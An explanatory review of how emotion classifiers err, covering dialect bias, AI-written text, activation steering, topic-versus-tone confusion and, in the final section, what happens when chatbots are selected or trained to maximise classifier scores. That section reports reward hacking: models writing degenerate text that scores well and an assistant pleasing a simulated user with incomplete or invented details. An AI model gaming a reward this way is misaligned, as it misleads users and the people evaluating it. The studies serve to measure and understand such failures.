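SpanEmo, an emotion classifier popular in social media research, wrongly flagged anger in 25% of the tweets with few AAVE features and 60% of those with many. The table shows how many times higher four models' error rates were on tweets with many AAVE features. RobertaGo is a RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions. Latimer is a version of GPT-4o mini trained further on texts such as folk tales and community oral histories.

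| Model | Anger wrongly flagged | Disgust wrongly flagged | Joy missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo | 2.3 times | No increase | 1.8 times |
| RobertaGo | 2.3 times | 2.5 times | Not given |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8 times | 2.9 times | 4.0 times |
| Latimer | 2.6 times | 2.3 times | 3.5 times |

Averaging over the emotions hides these differences. RobertaGo's average precision was 0.45 on the whole sample and 0.44 on the tweets with many AAVE features, and its average recall was 0.52 and 0.50. The averages barely change because the classifier raises more false alarms for anger on those tweets but fewer for joy, and the two nearly cancel out.

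Swearing seems to be part of the reason. Compared with the AAVE speakers' labels, the models' labels depended more on features that involve profanity, such as "his ass" used to mean "him". Annotators who didn't speak AAVE also relied more on these features, and for joy, anger and disgust the models' labels agreed more with theirs than with the AAVE speakers'. The models may have learned to rely on profanity from the people who labelled their training data.

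Some caution is needed about the exact rates, partly because Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present if a classifier scored it at 0.05 or higher. This is far below the usual threshold of 0.5 and inflates the false positive rates of SpanEmo and RobertaGo. The low threshold can't explain the whole pattern, because the two GPT models gave labels directly and showed a similar disparity. The gold labels are also less certain for AAVE. One or two people labelled each of those tweets, compared with an average of more than three for the others, and only three annotators spoke AAVE. But these three agreed closely about anger, with a kappa of 0.71. They also tended to see more emotion than the other annotators, except for disgust in tweets with many AAVE features. If anything, this tendency should have reduced false positives for anger.

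Unequal false positive rates greatly distort comparisons between groups. If 10% of tweets in both groups are angry and SpanEmo detects 80% of those, false positive rates of 25% and 60% would lead it to flag 30.5% of tweets in one group and 62% in the other. A researcher would report about twice as much anger in the second group, although the true rates are equal.

Dorn and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied the models to 2.7 million tweets matched with census data. The models tended to find more anger (a median correlation of 0.27) and less joy (−0.10) in tweets from neighbourhoods with a higher share of African American residents. Nobody labelled the tweets by neighbourhood, so we can't tell how much of this is error, but given the false positive rates, much of it could be.

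Recalibrating the whole collection with a single shift could correct the average anger estimate, but it would move every tweet's logit by the same amount, so the models would still overestimate anger in one group and underestimate it in the other. Separate shifts would require labelled texts from each group and a reliable way to tell which group a text belongs to. Even with separate shifts, a model that mistakes teasing for anger would still rank the two incorrectly.

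## Do the scores hold when a language model wrote the text?

The public classifiers described so far were all trained on human writing, so applying them to a language model's text is another case of domain shift. Two studies from 2026 measured the effect, and their results appear to conflict. In one, a classifier trained on human texts did little better than chance on tweets written by language models. In the other, a classifier's average scores rose with human readers' ratings for most emotions.

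### Tweets written to order

For *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) had six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, each write 1,000 tweets for each of ten emotion labels: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, irony, joy, sadness, sarcasm, surprise and trust. Alsadhan prompted the models to write about everyday topics, at roughly the length of a typical human text, without naming the emotion or using a direct synonym. The tweets were collected between December 2024 and March 2025, so newer models may write differently.

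Alsadhan then trained BERT to pick one of the ten labels for each text, using human texts, AI tweets or both.

| Trained on | F1 on human texts | F1 on AI tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| AI tweets | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Random guessing among ten equally common labels would give an F1 of about 0.10, so a classifier trained on human texts barely works on the AI tweets. A classifier trained on the AI tweets also does poorly on human texts, though BERT can learn to classify either source equally well when trained on it.

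The scores behind the average of 0.18 are very uneven. On GPT-4o's tweets, the classifier trained on human texts had an F1 of 0.75 for disgust but averaged 0.14 over the ten labels, so the other nine must have averaged about 0.07, which is worse than guessing. This can happen when a classifier assigns most texts to a few labels and almost never uses the rest.

### How much of the gap comes from the AI author?

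Alsadhan takes the results as a sign that language models encode emotion differently from people. But the human texts and the AI tweets also differ in ways other than who wrote them.

Only the models had to avoid naming the emotion. An angry person may write "I'm so angry", and a classifier can learn to rely on such words. A model that can't use them might write "Love how my neighbour starts drilling at six every Sunday." Most readers would recognise the anger, but a classifier might label the tweet as joy. People given the same instructions might have confused the classifier just as badly. Comparing the models with such people would show how much of the gap comes from the prompt.

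Alsadhan also analysed the texts with LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. It rated the tone of GPT-4o's anger tweets at 93, which means very cheerful, and that of the human anger texts at 1. Sarcasm like that in the neighbour example would produce this result, but so would tweets that failed to express anger.

The study can't distinguish these two possibilities because the gold label for an AI tweet is the emotion Alsadhan requested, and the paper reports no check of whether readers saw that emotion in the tweet. The F1 of 0.77 for training and testing on AI tweets doesn't distinguish them either, since it shows only that tweets written for different labels differ in some way. If models usually write about noises at night when asked for fear, BERT can learn to associate noises with the fear label. Alsadhan acknowledges that some labels may have attracted particular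 topics even though the prompt asked for everyday ones.

The human data has a similar problem. Alsadhan pooled four public datasets, and a text's label is often enough to tell which dataset it came from. One dataset supplied the irony label, another supplied sarcasm, and two very large ones supplied joy, sadness, anger, fear and surprise. The list of datasets gives no source for disgust, trust or anticipation.

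LIWC also estimates how personal and self-disclosing a text sounds. The human texts for the five labels in the large datasets scored 98 or 99, while those for disgust, irony, anticipation and sarcasm scored between 23 and 42. BERT could therefore narrow down the label by recognising a dataset's style, which would raise its F1 on human texts but not on AI tweets. The results on AI tweets fit this explanation, since F1 for anger, fear, joy and surprise was low on every model's tweets and most of the higher scores were for labels from outside the large datasets. Confirming it would require a list of which labels BERT confused with which.

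AI authorship alone doesn't always lower a classifier's score. Alsadhan ran a parallel experiment on personality traits in Arabic, again using the requested trait as the gold label for AI texts. A classifier trained on human texts had an F1 of 0.45 on other human texts and 0.54 on AI texts. The classifier was weak because the human dataset had only 1,335 texts.

A single classifier can evidently handle both human and AI texts if it has labelled examples of both. As the last row of the table shows, adding AI tweets to the human training texts raised F1 on AI tweets from 0.18 to 0.73 and lowered it on human texts by just 0.06. Alsadhan is less encouraging and describes the AI tweets as adding noise to the training data, because the classifier trained on both sources did slightly worse on each than one trained on that source alone.

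The experiment therefore shows that a good score on human texts does not guarantee a good score on AI texts. But the drop from 0.77 to 0.18 is a poor estimate of the drop a typical user would see, because it combines the effects of AI authorship, the ban on naming emotions, unchecked labels and mixed training data.

### Readers and a classifier rate the same texts

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked readers in order to find out whether people notice when researchers use activation steering, which pushes a language model towards an emotion by changing the numbers inside it.

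Like RoBERTa, a Llama 3 model represents text as vectors in each of its layers. The researchers ran GoEmotions comments through such a model, after merging the labels into Ekman's six emotions and neutral. For each layer, they took the average vector for comments with the target emotion, ā(t), and subtracted the average for the other categories, ā(C):

v = ā(t) − ā(C)

While the model was writing, they added a multiple of this difference to its own vector a in every layer:

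a′ = a + λv

A larger λ should make the emotion stronger. Diallo and colleagues used eight values from 0 to 0.35 and 19 prompts, such as "Write a letter to your parents." They recruited 227 people whose first language was English and excluded 37, leaving ten readers for each prompt. The readers rated how strongly each text conveyed each of the six emotions, from 0 to 7. The researchers also scored the texts with j-hartmann's classifier.

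For each target emotion and each value of λ, they averaged the readers' ratings and the classifier's scores, and then correlated the two sets of averages. The table also shows single-rater reliability, the intraclass correlation for one reader. It is close to 1 if the ratings mostly reflect differences between texts, and close to 0 if they mostly reflect chance or differences between readers.

| Target emotion | Readers' rating, no steering | Readers' rating, strongest steering | Correlation with classifier | Single-rater reliability |
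|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 | 0.43 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 | 0.36 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 | 0.24 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.42 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 | 0.33 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 | 0.05 |

The correlations average 0.776. The paper's abstract describes this as agreement about text quality, but the calculation in the body uses the emotion ratings.

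The low correlation for surprise is weak evidence about the classifier. Steering barely changed how surprised the texts seemed, so there was no trend for the classifier to detect, and the readers hardly agreed with one another about surprise. For the other five emotions, individual readers differed a lot, but the average of ten readers was fairly reliable (0.71 to 0.87).

### What a correlation of 0.985 supports

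Each correlation is based on only eight points, each the average score of 19 texts. If the points were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the anger correlation would run from about 0.11 to 0.95.

The averaging matters even more than the number of points, because it removes the differences between individual texts. Suppose readers rate three weakly steered texts 1, 2 and 3 for fear, and three strongly steered ones 4, 5 and 6. A classifier scores the first three 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other three 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its average rises from 0.2 to 0.8 as the readers' average rises from 2 to 5, but within each group it ranks the texts in the reverse of the readers' order. The correlations in the table are therefore evidence about trends in averages, but they can't show whether any particular text is labeled correctly.

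Almost any score that rises steadily with λ would have done well on this test, even one computed without the texts. The correlation between λ itself and the readers' average ratings is 0.97 for disgust, 0.97 for fear, 0.98 for sadness and 0.80 for joy, nearly the same as the classifier's. For anger it is 0.96, much higher than the classifier's.

The classifier also overestimated how large the changes were. Its scores for disgust, fear and joy rose to between 0.9 and 1, while the readers' average never reached 5 out of 7. Joy is the clearest example because readers already saw some in the unsteered texts, rating it 2.57, and their rating peaked at 4.63. The classifier's score went from near zero to near one, so a researcher who had only that score would think the model had changed from expressing almost no joy to expressing extreme joy.

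A classifier's score estimates how likely a label is to apply, so a score already close to 1 can't rise much further, even if the emotion becomes far more intense. When the texts expressed more disgust, readers also saw more anger in them, but the classifier's scores for other emotions stayed flat or fell. Diallo and colleagues describe the classifier as highly selective, but some of this selectivity is a distortion from softmax, which makes the scores add up to 1.

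The classifier did worst on anger. As the researchers steered the model towards anger, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just above 0.5. Readers saw both emotions in the most strongly steered texts, with slightly more anger (3.10) than disgust (2.68). Giving each text its highest-scoring label would have classed many of the angry texts as disgusted.

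The classifier's task was probably easier than it would be on ordinary chatbot output, because the steering vectors came from GoEmotions and j-hartmann trained the classifier partly on the same dataset. The steering therefore pushed the texts towards the style of comments that GoEmotions raters had labelled as disgust or fear, a style the classifier had learned to recognise. The classifier might have done worse if the emotion had come from a prompt or from a model's normal training. The readers had no such connection to GoEmotions, so their ratings still confirm that the emotions were there.

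The readers weren't completely independent of the classifier's training data either. To take part, they had to identify the main emotion in at least three of five texts from ISEAR, a collection of students' reports of emotional events that the classifier was partly trained on. The texts were clear examples, so this probably had only a small effect.

The strongest steering also damaged the texts. Readers rated the comprehensibility of unsteered texts at about 5.8 out of 7, but rated texts at the highest disgust setting at only 2.8. Most of the rise in disgust ratings came at the higher settings. Between λ = 0 and 0.15, where the texts stayed clear, the disgust rating rose only from 0.75 to 1.98. Ordinary chatbots mostly produce text at this mild end of the scale, which contributes much less to the correlation.

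### How both results can be true

The two studies asked different things of their classifiers.

| | Alsadhan | Diallo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Tweets that don't name the emotion | Answers to 19 prompts, with the emotion amplified inside the model |
| Compared with | The emotion requested | Readers' average ratings |
| Classifier has to | Pick one of ten labels for each tweet | Give higher average scores when readers do |
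| Result | F1 of 0.18 | Mean correlation of 0.776 |

The results for anger show that a classifier's scores can track readers' ratings even when its highest-scoring label is often wrong. The average anger score rose roughly in line with the readers' ratings, with a correlation of 0.758. But disgust usually scored higher than anger, so the classifier would have produced few correct anger labels if it had to give each text a single label. A researcher who reads "correlation of 0.76 with human judgement" in a paper could easily assume that most of the labels were right.

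Neither study settles how accurate a public classifier is on a chatbot's normal replies. Alsadhan trained new classifiers on unusual data, and Diallo and colleagues didn't report accuracy on individual texts. Their experiment does show that a large change in the emotion of a model's writing can change a classifier's average scores, provided the prompts stay the same.

Diallo and colleagues describe style as how a model says something, separate from what it says, but steering changed the content of the texts even when the prompt stayed the same. One prompt asked for a typical day for a family in the 1980s. Without steering, the family eats spaghetti and watches television together. With the strongest steering towards sadness, the father works long hours in a factory for little pay and the children "feel unloved in a world that seems unfair." With moderate steering towards anger, the narrator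 stays fairly calm but describes a family too poor for a washing machine. A classifier could detect these changes from the subject matter, without recognising the tone.

### A fearful tone or a frightening topic?

There is a serious risk that a classifier will confuse topic with tone when people ask chatbots about emotional subjects. In the study of mental health answers described earlier, Varastehnezhad and colleagues asked each language model twenty questions and scored the answers for fear with a larger version of the newer Cardiff model. Fear averaged 0.616 across all 2,880 answers, making it the second most prominent emotion after optimism.

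Each question named one of three conditions (depression, anxiety or stress), and most also described the user, for example as a man or a university student. The table shows how much the average fear score depended on the condition, the user description and the model.

| Factor | Lowest average fear score | Highest average fear score |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the user | 0.608 (old) | 0.628 (university student) |
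| Model | 0.567 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.665 (Copilot) |
| Condition | 0.324 (depression) | 0.974 (anxiety) |

The condition changed the score by 0.65, more than six times as much as the choice of model did. Varastehnezhad and colleagues interpret this as a sign of empathy. They think the models recognise the emotion behind each condition and reflect it back to users, which validates the users' experience.

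The numbers make this hard to believe. An average of 0.974 requires nearly every answer to have scored very high. At most about 50 of the 960 answers about anxiety can have scored below 0.5, which is roughly the number of answers to just one of the twenty questions (48). The classifier must therefore have found fear in most answers to nearly all of the questions. These included what treatment costs, how often to see a specialist and whether any over-the-counter medicines help, and eight different chatbots are unlikely to sound frightened when answering such practical questions.

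The study's own sentiment scores also suggest that the tone was calm. A second classifier, which only distinguishes negative, neutral and positive text, gave the answers about anxiety the lowest negative score of the three groups (0.194, compared with 0.225 for stress and 0.266 for depression) and the highest positive and neutral scores. If these answers had been the most fearful, they should have been among the most negative, because fear is an unpleasant emotion.

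The topic is a more likely explanation. People who mention anxiety or panic in tweets are often describing their own, so a classifier trained on tweets can do well by treating these words as signs of fear. This shortcut fails on text that explains anxiety to someone else.

Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, found that emotion classifiers use a text's topic as a shortcut. They sorted the texts in six datasets by topic and found that some topics were associated with particular emotions. In ISEAR, death was associated with sadness, accidents with fear, and alcohol with disgust. A classifier trained on such data might label "I organized the service for my aunt's funeral" as sadness, although Wegge and Klinger think pride fits better.

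They then trained classifiers with one topic left out and compared F1 on that topic with F1 on the topics in the training data. On ISEAR, F1 was 0.59 on the left-out topics and 0.68 on the others. A classifier trained without texts about death labelled a report of a close friend's unexpected death as joy, perhaps because it had learned to associate friends with happy events. The average difference across the five datasets with emotion labels was only 0.04, so these classifiers learned much more than topics.

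The size of this gap doesn't show how often a classifier would misread a calm text about a frightening subject. The held-out texts came from the same dataset as the rest, and in most of them the emotion presumably matched the topic. In medical advice about anxiety, nearly every answer discusses the emotion without expressing it.

Wegge and Klinger also tried to remove the shortcut. They added a second network that predicts the topic from the classifier's vectors, and trained the classifier to make this prediction fail. On ISEAR, F1 on missing topics rose from 0.59 to 0.65. On a dataset of political tweets, it fell from 0.46 to 0.23, probably because the classifier had relied mainly on the topic. Removing the shortcut would be harder still for answers about anxiety, since the topic and the emotion have similar names.

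### A control for the topic

To find out what the fear score measures, researchers would have to vary topic and tone separately. They could take answers about anxiety and about a less emotional subject, such as back pain, and have people write a calm and a frightened version of each. The table shows the expected fear scores for a classifier that responds only to topic and for one that responds only to tone.

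| Text | Follows the topic | Follows the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Calm answer about anxiety | High | Low |
| Frightened answer about anxiety | High | High |
| Calm answer about back pain | Low | Low |
| Frightened answer about back pain | Low | High |

Only the first and last rows can distinguish the two. A real classifier would probably fall in between, and the differences between rows would show how much each factor matters.

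An easier version would use existing leaflets in which health services answer the same questions about anxiety. A researcher could confirm with a few readers that the leaflets sound calm, then score them with the classifier. If they also scored about 0.97, a chatbot's score of 0.97 would be no evidence of a fearful tone. Replacing the word "anxiety" with "this condition" in the chatbots' answers would also help, although words such as "worry" and "panic" would remain.

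When models answer the same questions, they all write about anxiety equally often, which removes much of the problem but not all of it. Copilot's average fear score was 0.098 higher than GPT-4o mini's. This could mean that Copilot's answers sound more worried, or that they repeat the name of the condition more often or spend more space listing symptoms. Varastehnezhad and colleagues had no human ratings to distinguish these explanations, and they recommend adding human evaluation in future work.

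An error in the tables also affects some of their comparisons between models. The gratitude scores match the disapproval scores for all eight models, all six descriptions of the user and all three conditions, so at least one set must be wrong. Mixtral has the highest score for both, at 0.346. Varastehnezhad and colleagues cite its disapproval score as a reason to be careful about using it for mental health support, but that score may be wrong.

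### Replies to hate speech

Tone also differs from topic when a chatbot argues against something hateful. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding*, Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025) had three language models reply to about 7,000 hateful comments. They used three prompts, asking for compassion in one of them, and scored the replies with SamLowe's classifier.

The most common emotion in the replies was approval. The researchers read some of the replies labelled as joy and found that the classifier seemed to rely too much on words such as "fun", "party" and "celebrate". Most of the replies labelled as love contained the word "love". A reply that tells someone to celebrate our differences may be a firm rebuke, so the label can misrepresent its tone. A user who trusted the scores might conclude that the models respond to hatred with affection.

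The classifier labelled more than half of the hateful comments themselves as neutral, while a prompted language model, Mistral 7B, detected anger in 65% of the comments from one dataset and 85% from the other. Ngueajio and colleagues see this as evidence that Mistral understands emotional cues better.

However, the two models had different tasks. SamLowe's classifier estimates which emotion readers would think the writer expressed, whereas Mistral was prompted for the emotion that the text "evokes". A flat statement that a minority should live apart may express little emotion and still make a reader furious. Without human labels for both tasks, the study can't show which model was more accurate.

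The researchers also used a separate classifier to check whether the replies were themselves hateful, and it made a similar mistake. One reply called the idea that Jews run the world a "harmful and baseless stereotype" and scored 0.89 for hatefulness, apparently because it repeated the claim it was rejecting. With the simplest prompt on one dataset, the classifier flagged 5.6% of the replies by Cohere's model and 0.2% of those by Llama. Some of the Cohere model's replies were inappropriate, but part of the gap may exist because it repeated the original comment more often.

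### How two equally angry models can look different

Unequal false positive rates distort comparisons between models just as they do between groups of writers. Suppose chatbots A and B each write 1,000 replies, of which 2% are angry. The classifier detects 60% of the angry replies from both, but its false positive rate is 5% for A and 10% for B, perhaps because B often quotes users' complaints before answering them.

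| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry replies | 20 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 12 | 12 |
| Wrongly flagged | 49 | 98 |
| Total flagged | 61 (6.1%) | 110 (11.0%) |

Model B's replies appear to be angry nearly twice as often as model A's, although both models produce angry replies equally often. A standard significance test would give a p-value below 0.001. Collecting more replies would make the false result look even more certain, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the difference in false positive rates.

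Unequal errors can also reverse a ranking. If 8% of model A's replies were angry, the classifier would flag 9.4% of them, less than the 11.0% it flags for model B. By the earlier formula for the flagged share, A's true rate would have to reach about 11%, more than five times B's, before the classifier flagged both models equally often.

When an emotion is rare, false positives affect the flagged share much more than missed cases do. If the classifier detected only 30% of model A's angry replies instead of 60%, the flagged share would fall from 6.1% to 5.5%. Because nearly all the replies are calm, a small change in the share of calm replies it wrongly flags would have a larger effect.

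Researchers have found unequal errors when they have looked for them. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) used a classifier trained on human fiction to label the settings of AI-written stories, which is a different task from labelling emotions but has the same problem. Two annotators checked 600 sentences by four models in two languages, and the classifier was right about 77% to 85% of the time in most combinations of model and language. An overall accuracy of around 80% would have hidden how uneven its errors were. It tended to assign a setting to badly formed sentences that had none, and most of those sentences came from one model, Mistral 3.2, especially in German.

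Alsadhan's results suggest the same for emotions. With the same prompt, the classifier trained on human texts had an F1 for disgust of 0.75 on GPT-4o's tweets, 0.66 on Gemini's and lower scores on the other four models' tweets. If a study used this classifier to compare how much disgust the models express, its results would partly reflect how well the classifier detects disgust in each model's text.

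Classifier errors are much less of a problem when they affect human and AI text equally, and some researchers argue that theirs do. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave versions of the OLMo language model the openings of published stories and compared the models' continuations with the originals. They labelled each sentence with a classifier based on GoEmotions and adapted to fiction. After the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the continuations had fewer sentences of conflict, surprise and curiosity and more neutral ones. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier misses some intense emotion, but argue that it does so equally in human and AI text, so the real difference is larger than the measured one.

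The argument is sound if the error rates are equal. As the formula for the flagged share implies, equal error rates shrink a true difference but don't reverse it, as long as the classifier flags texts with the emotion more often than texts without it.

Small differences in the classifier's error rates between human and AI text would matter here because the emotions are common. In the human stories from *The New Yorker*, the classifier labelled about 41% of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity. Suppose the true share were 40% in both human and AI text, with a false positive rate of 5% for both. If the classifier found 70% of these sentences in the human text and 60% in the AI text, it would flag 31% and 27% of all sentences, respectively. AI fiction would then appear to express these emotions less often, by four percentage points, even though the true shares were equal. The classifier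 agreed fairly well with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.68 for groups of related emotions, but a single kappa can't show whether its error rates were the same for both sources.

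## What happens when a model is trained or selected to please the classifier?

In the comparisons described so far, the classifier only measured texts, so its errors could mislead researchers but did not affect what the models wrote. When developers use the scores to select a chatbot's replies or to train it, the errors also affect its output. Any reply that the classifier wrongly scores as warm then gains the same advantage as a truly warm one.

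### Keeping the highest-scoring reply

The simpler method is best-of-n selection, which doesn't change the model. The model writes n replies to the same message, the classifier scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 candidate replies and 10% of them are truly warm. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and the developer keeps only the replies it flags as warm.

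| | Warm | Not warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flagged and kept | 60 | 45 | 105 |

The classifier labels 100% of the kept replies as warm, but readers would find about 57% of them warm. Selection still helped a great deal, since only 10% of the candidates were warm, but the score doesn't reflect the 43% of kept replies that the classifier mislabeled.

Generating more candidates makes a flagged reply more likely but doesn't raise the 57%. The chance that at least one of n candidates gets flagged is 1 − 0.895ⁿ, which is 67% for ten candidates and 99% for forty. With forty or more, nearly every user gets a flagged reply.

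Choosing the highest-scoring reply can even make the result worse. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a string of hearts and pet names that ignores the user's problem but scores higher than any truly warm reply. With ten candidates, the chance that such a reply appears and is chosen is 1%. With 1,000 candidates it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is 99%. A developer who first tested the classifier on 500 random replies would probably not have seen one.

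Choosing between prompts or models by their classifier scores can also select for the classifier's errors. If twenty prompts produce equally warm replies, the developer will tend to pick the one whose replies the classifier most often mislabels as warm.

### Training on the score

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply, the classifier scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score is called the reward. Because a model can drift into nonsense that happens to score well, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The aim is then to score highly while still writing much as before:

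maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

Here π is the model in training, ρ is the original model, and r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x. E is the average over π's replies. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over the same replies. It is 0 if the two models are identical. If training removed half of the original replies and doubled the probability of the rest, it would be ln 2, or about 0.69. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty.

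Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the best possible solution to this problem:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Ideal training therefore multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This shows why training can do more damage than selection. Suppose a nonsensical reply has an original probability of one in a million and a reward of 10, while every other reply has a reward of 0.

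| Method | How often the nonsensical reply appears |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0001% |
| Best of 1,000 candidates | 0.1% |
| Training with β = 2 | 0.015% |
| Training with β = 1 | 2.2% |
| Training with β = 0.5 | 99.8% |

Selection can only choose from the replies that the original model writes, whereas training can turn a reply that nobody would ever have seen into the usual output. A text that rare is also likely to differ from anything in the classifier's training data. In effect, training creates its own domain shift towards texts that the classifier scores too highly.

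Ziegler and colleagues saw this happen with a sentiment classifier they had trained to label Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They used its logit as the reward for a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that continued passages from novels. Without the penalty, the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Another continuation included the phrase "Love this ride", which fits a product review better than a novel.

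With the penalty, the text stayed readable, so the researchers could test whether people liked it. They trained another model on 5,000 comparisons in which people had picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. Three people then compared the two models' continuations of each of 1,024 new passages, and the majority preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time. The classifier had learned what makes a product review positive, which is evidently a poor guide to what makes a scene in a novel happy. The paper doesn't compare the classifier-trained model with the untrained one, so training on the classifier may still have made the continuations happier.

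### Emotion rewards in chatbots

*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) tested eight rewards for a chatbot. Two used DeepMoji, a model trained on tweets to predict which of 64 emojis fits a text, with its predictions converted to a score from negative to positive. One bot's reward was the sentiment of its own messages, and another's was the sentiment of the user's replies. All the bots learned from about 45,000 recorded exchanges, with a penalty like the one above.

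Eighty online workers chatted with these bots and rated each one from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The table shows some of the results.

| Reward | Quality | Diversity | Empathy | Total of five ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | 2.65 | 4.05 | 3.08 | 16.03 |
| Less repetition by the bot | 2.48 | 2.95 | 3.65 | 15.48 |
| Positive sentiment from the user | 2.60 | 2.90 | 3.23 | 14.40 |
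| Positive sentiment from the bot | 1.90 | 1.88 | 3.20 | 12.05 |

The bot trained to sound positive scored higher on sentiment than the original, but it had the lowest quality rating and the lowest total of all eight bots. Each rating is an average of 40 and uncertain by about half a point, so the order of the middle bots means little. The 0.75-point quality gap between this bot and the original is harder to attribute to chance.

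The bot may have been both cheerful, as DeepMoji scored it, and so repetitive that people disliked talking to it. Even a perfect classifier would have rewarded such a bot, because the reward covered only sentiment. The users' own messages would not have revealed the problem either, because on a combined measure of sentiment and laughter, users responded more positively to this bot than to any of the other seven.

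In *Learning to Generate Prompts for Dialogue Generation through Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Su, Chi and colleagues left the chatbot unchanged and trained a second model to write a short prompt that goes before the user's message. The reward was the probability that a BERT classifier trained on GoEmotions gave to a chosen emotion in the chatbot's reply. A separate automatic score measured coherence, meaning how well the reply fitted the user's message. For each of two chatbots, the table shows averages over six emotions for the better-scoring of two handwritten prompts and the better-scoring of two trained prompt writers.

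| Chatbot | Prompt | Emotion score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | None | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| DialoGPT | Handwritten | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| DialoGPT | Trained | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Blenderbot | None | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Blenderbot | Handwritten | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Blenderbot | Trained | 0.31 | 0.75 |

Su and colleagues consider the loss of coherence acceptable, but the emotion score doesn't reliably show how large the loss is. When they steered a small version of GPT-3 towards pride, one prompt writer reached an emotion score of 0.71 with a coherence of 0.86, and another reached 0.79 with a coherence of 0.42. With the second writer, the replies were also far more predictable and more alike. A developer who looked only at the emotion score would choose the second writer, even though there is little reason to trust a difference of 0.08 when GoEmotions has so few examples of pride.

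Workers also compared 30 of the DialoGPT replies, giving 90 judgements on emotion in total. They favoured the trained prompts over no prompt for emotion, and Su and colleagues report that coherence was maintained. The automatic coherence scores conflict with that report, but the sample is too small to settle which is right.

More recently, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, used a simulated user's emotions as the source of reward. They trained an assistant that helps users with tasks such as finding and booking a place. The simulated user, itself a language model, replied to the assistant and stated an emotion, which scored +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The researchers rewarded replies that scored higher than alternative replies to the same message. They also tried a reward for completing the task.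 The table gives results from 3,000 simulated conversations per system, with Llama 3.2 as the underlying model. An error is a detail that the assistant left out or invented.

| Reward | Task success | User sentiment | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Sentiment only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Rewarding sentiment alone produced the most contented simulated users and the fewest completed tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that the assistant could please the simulated user with incomplete or made-up information. But the result depends on the underlying model. With Microsoft's Phi-3.5, the sentiment reward raised task success from 47.5% to 49.8%, though errors increased there too.

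Real users rated the system trained with both rewards but not the one trained on sentiment alone, so nobody knows whether they would have liked the second. They gave the combined system an average of 4.22 out of 5 for how they felt afterwards, against 4.05 for a version with no emotion training and no reinforcement learning. These two versions differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the emotion reward contributed. The paper reports significant differences only in comparisons with an older system.

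### How true quality falls as the score rises

Finding where training goes wrong requires knowing the true quality of the replies at every stage, which would take an enormous number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this with a simulation. They replaced human raters with a large reward model, a model that predicts how much people will like a reply, and used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of replies to train and test smaller reward models. They then selected replies, or trained a language model, to score highly on a small reward model, the proxy, and tracked the large model's score as the true quality.

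The true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the true score followed this formula closely:

R = d(a − b·d), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding formula is R = d(a − b·ln d), with different constants. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.3, selection gives these results:

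| Candidates per prompt | Change in true score |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.76 |
| 100 | +0.82 |
| 1,000 | +0.66 |
| 60,000 | +0.16 |

The best choice in this example is about 43 candidates. A developer who sees only the proxy score cannot find that point, because the score is still rising there.

Gao and colleagues think true quality falls mainly because the replies move outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each additional point on the proxy would bring half a point of true quality, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall.

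Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data were more robust. At a given distance from the original model, the true score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty only had the effect of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

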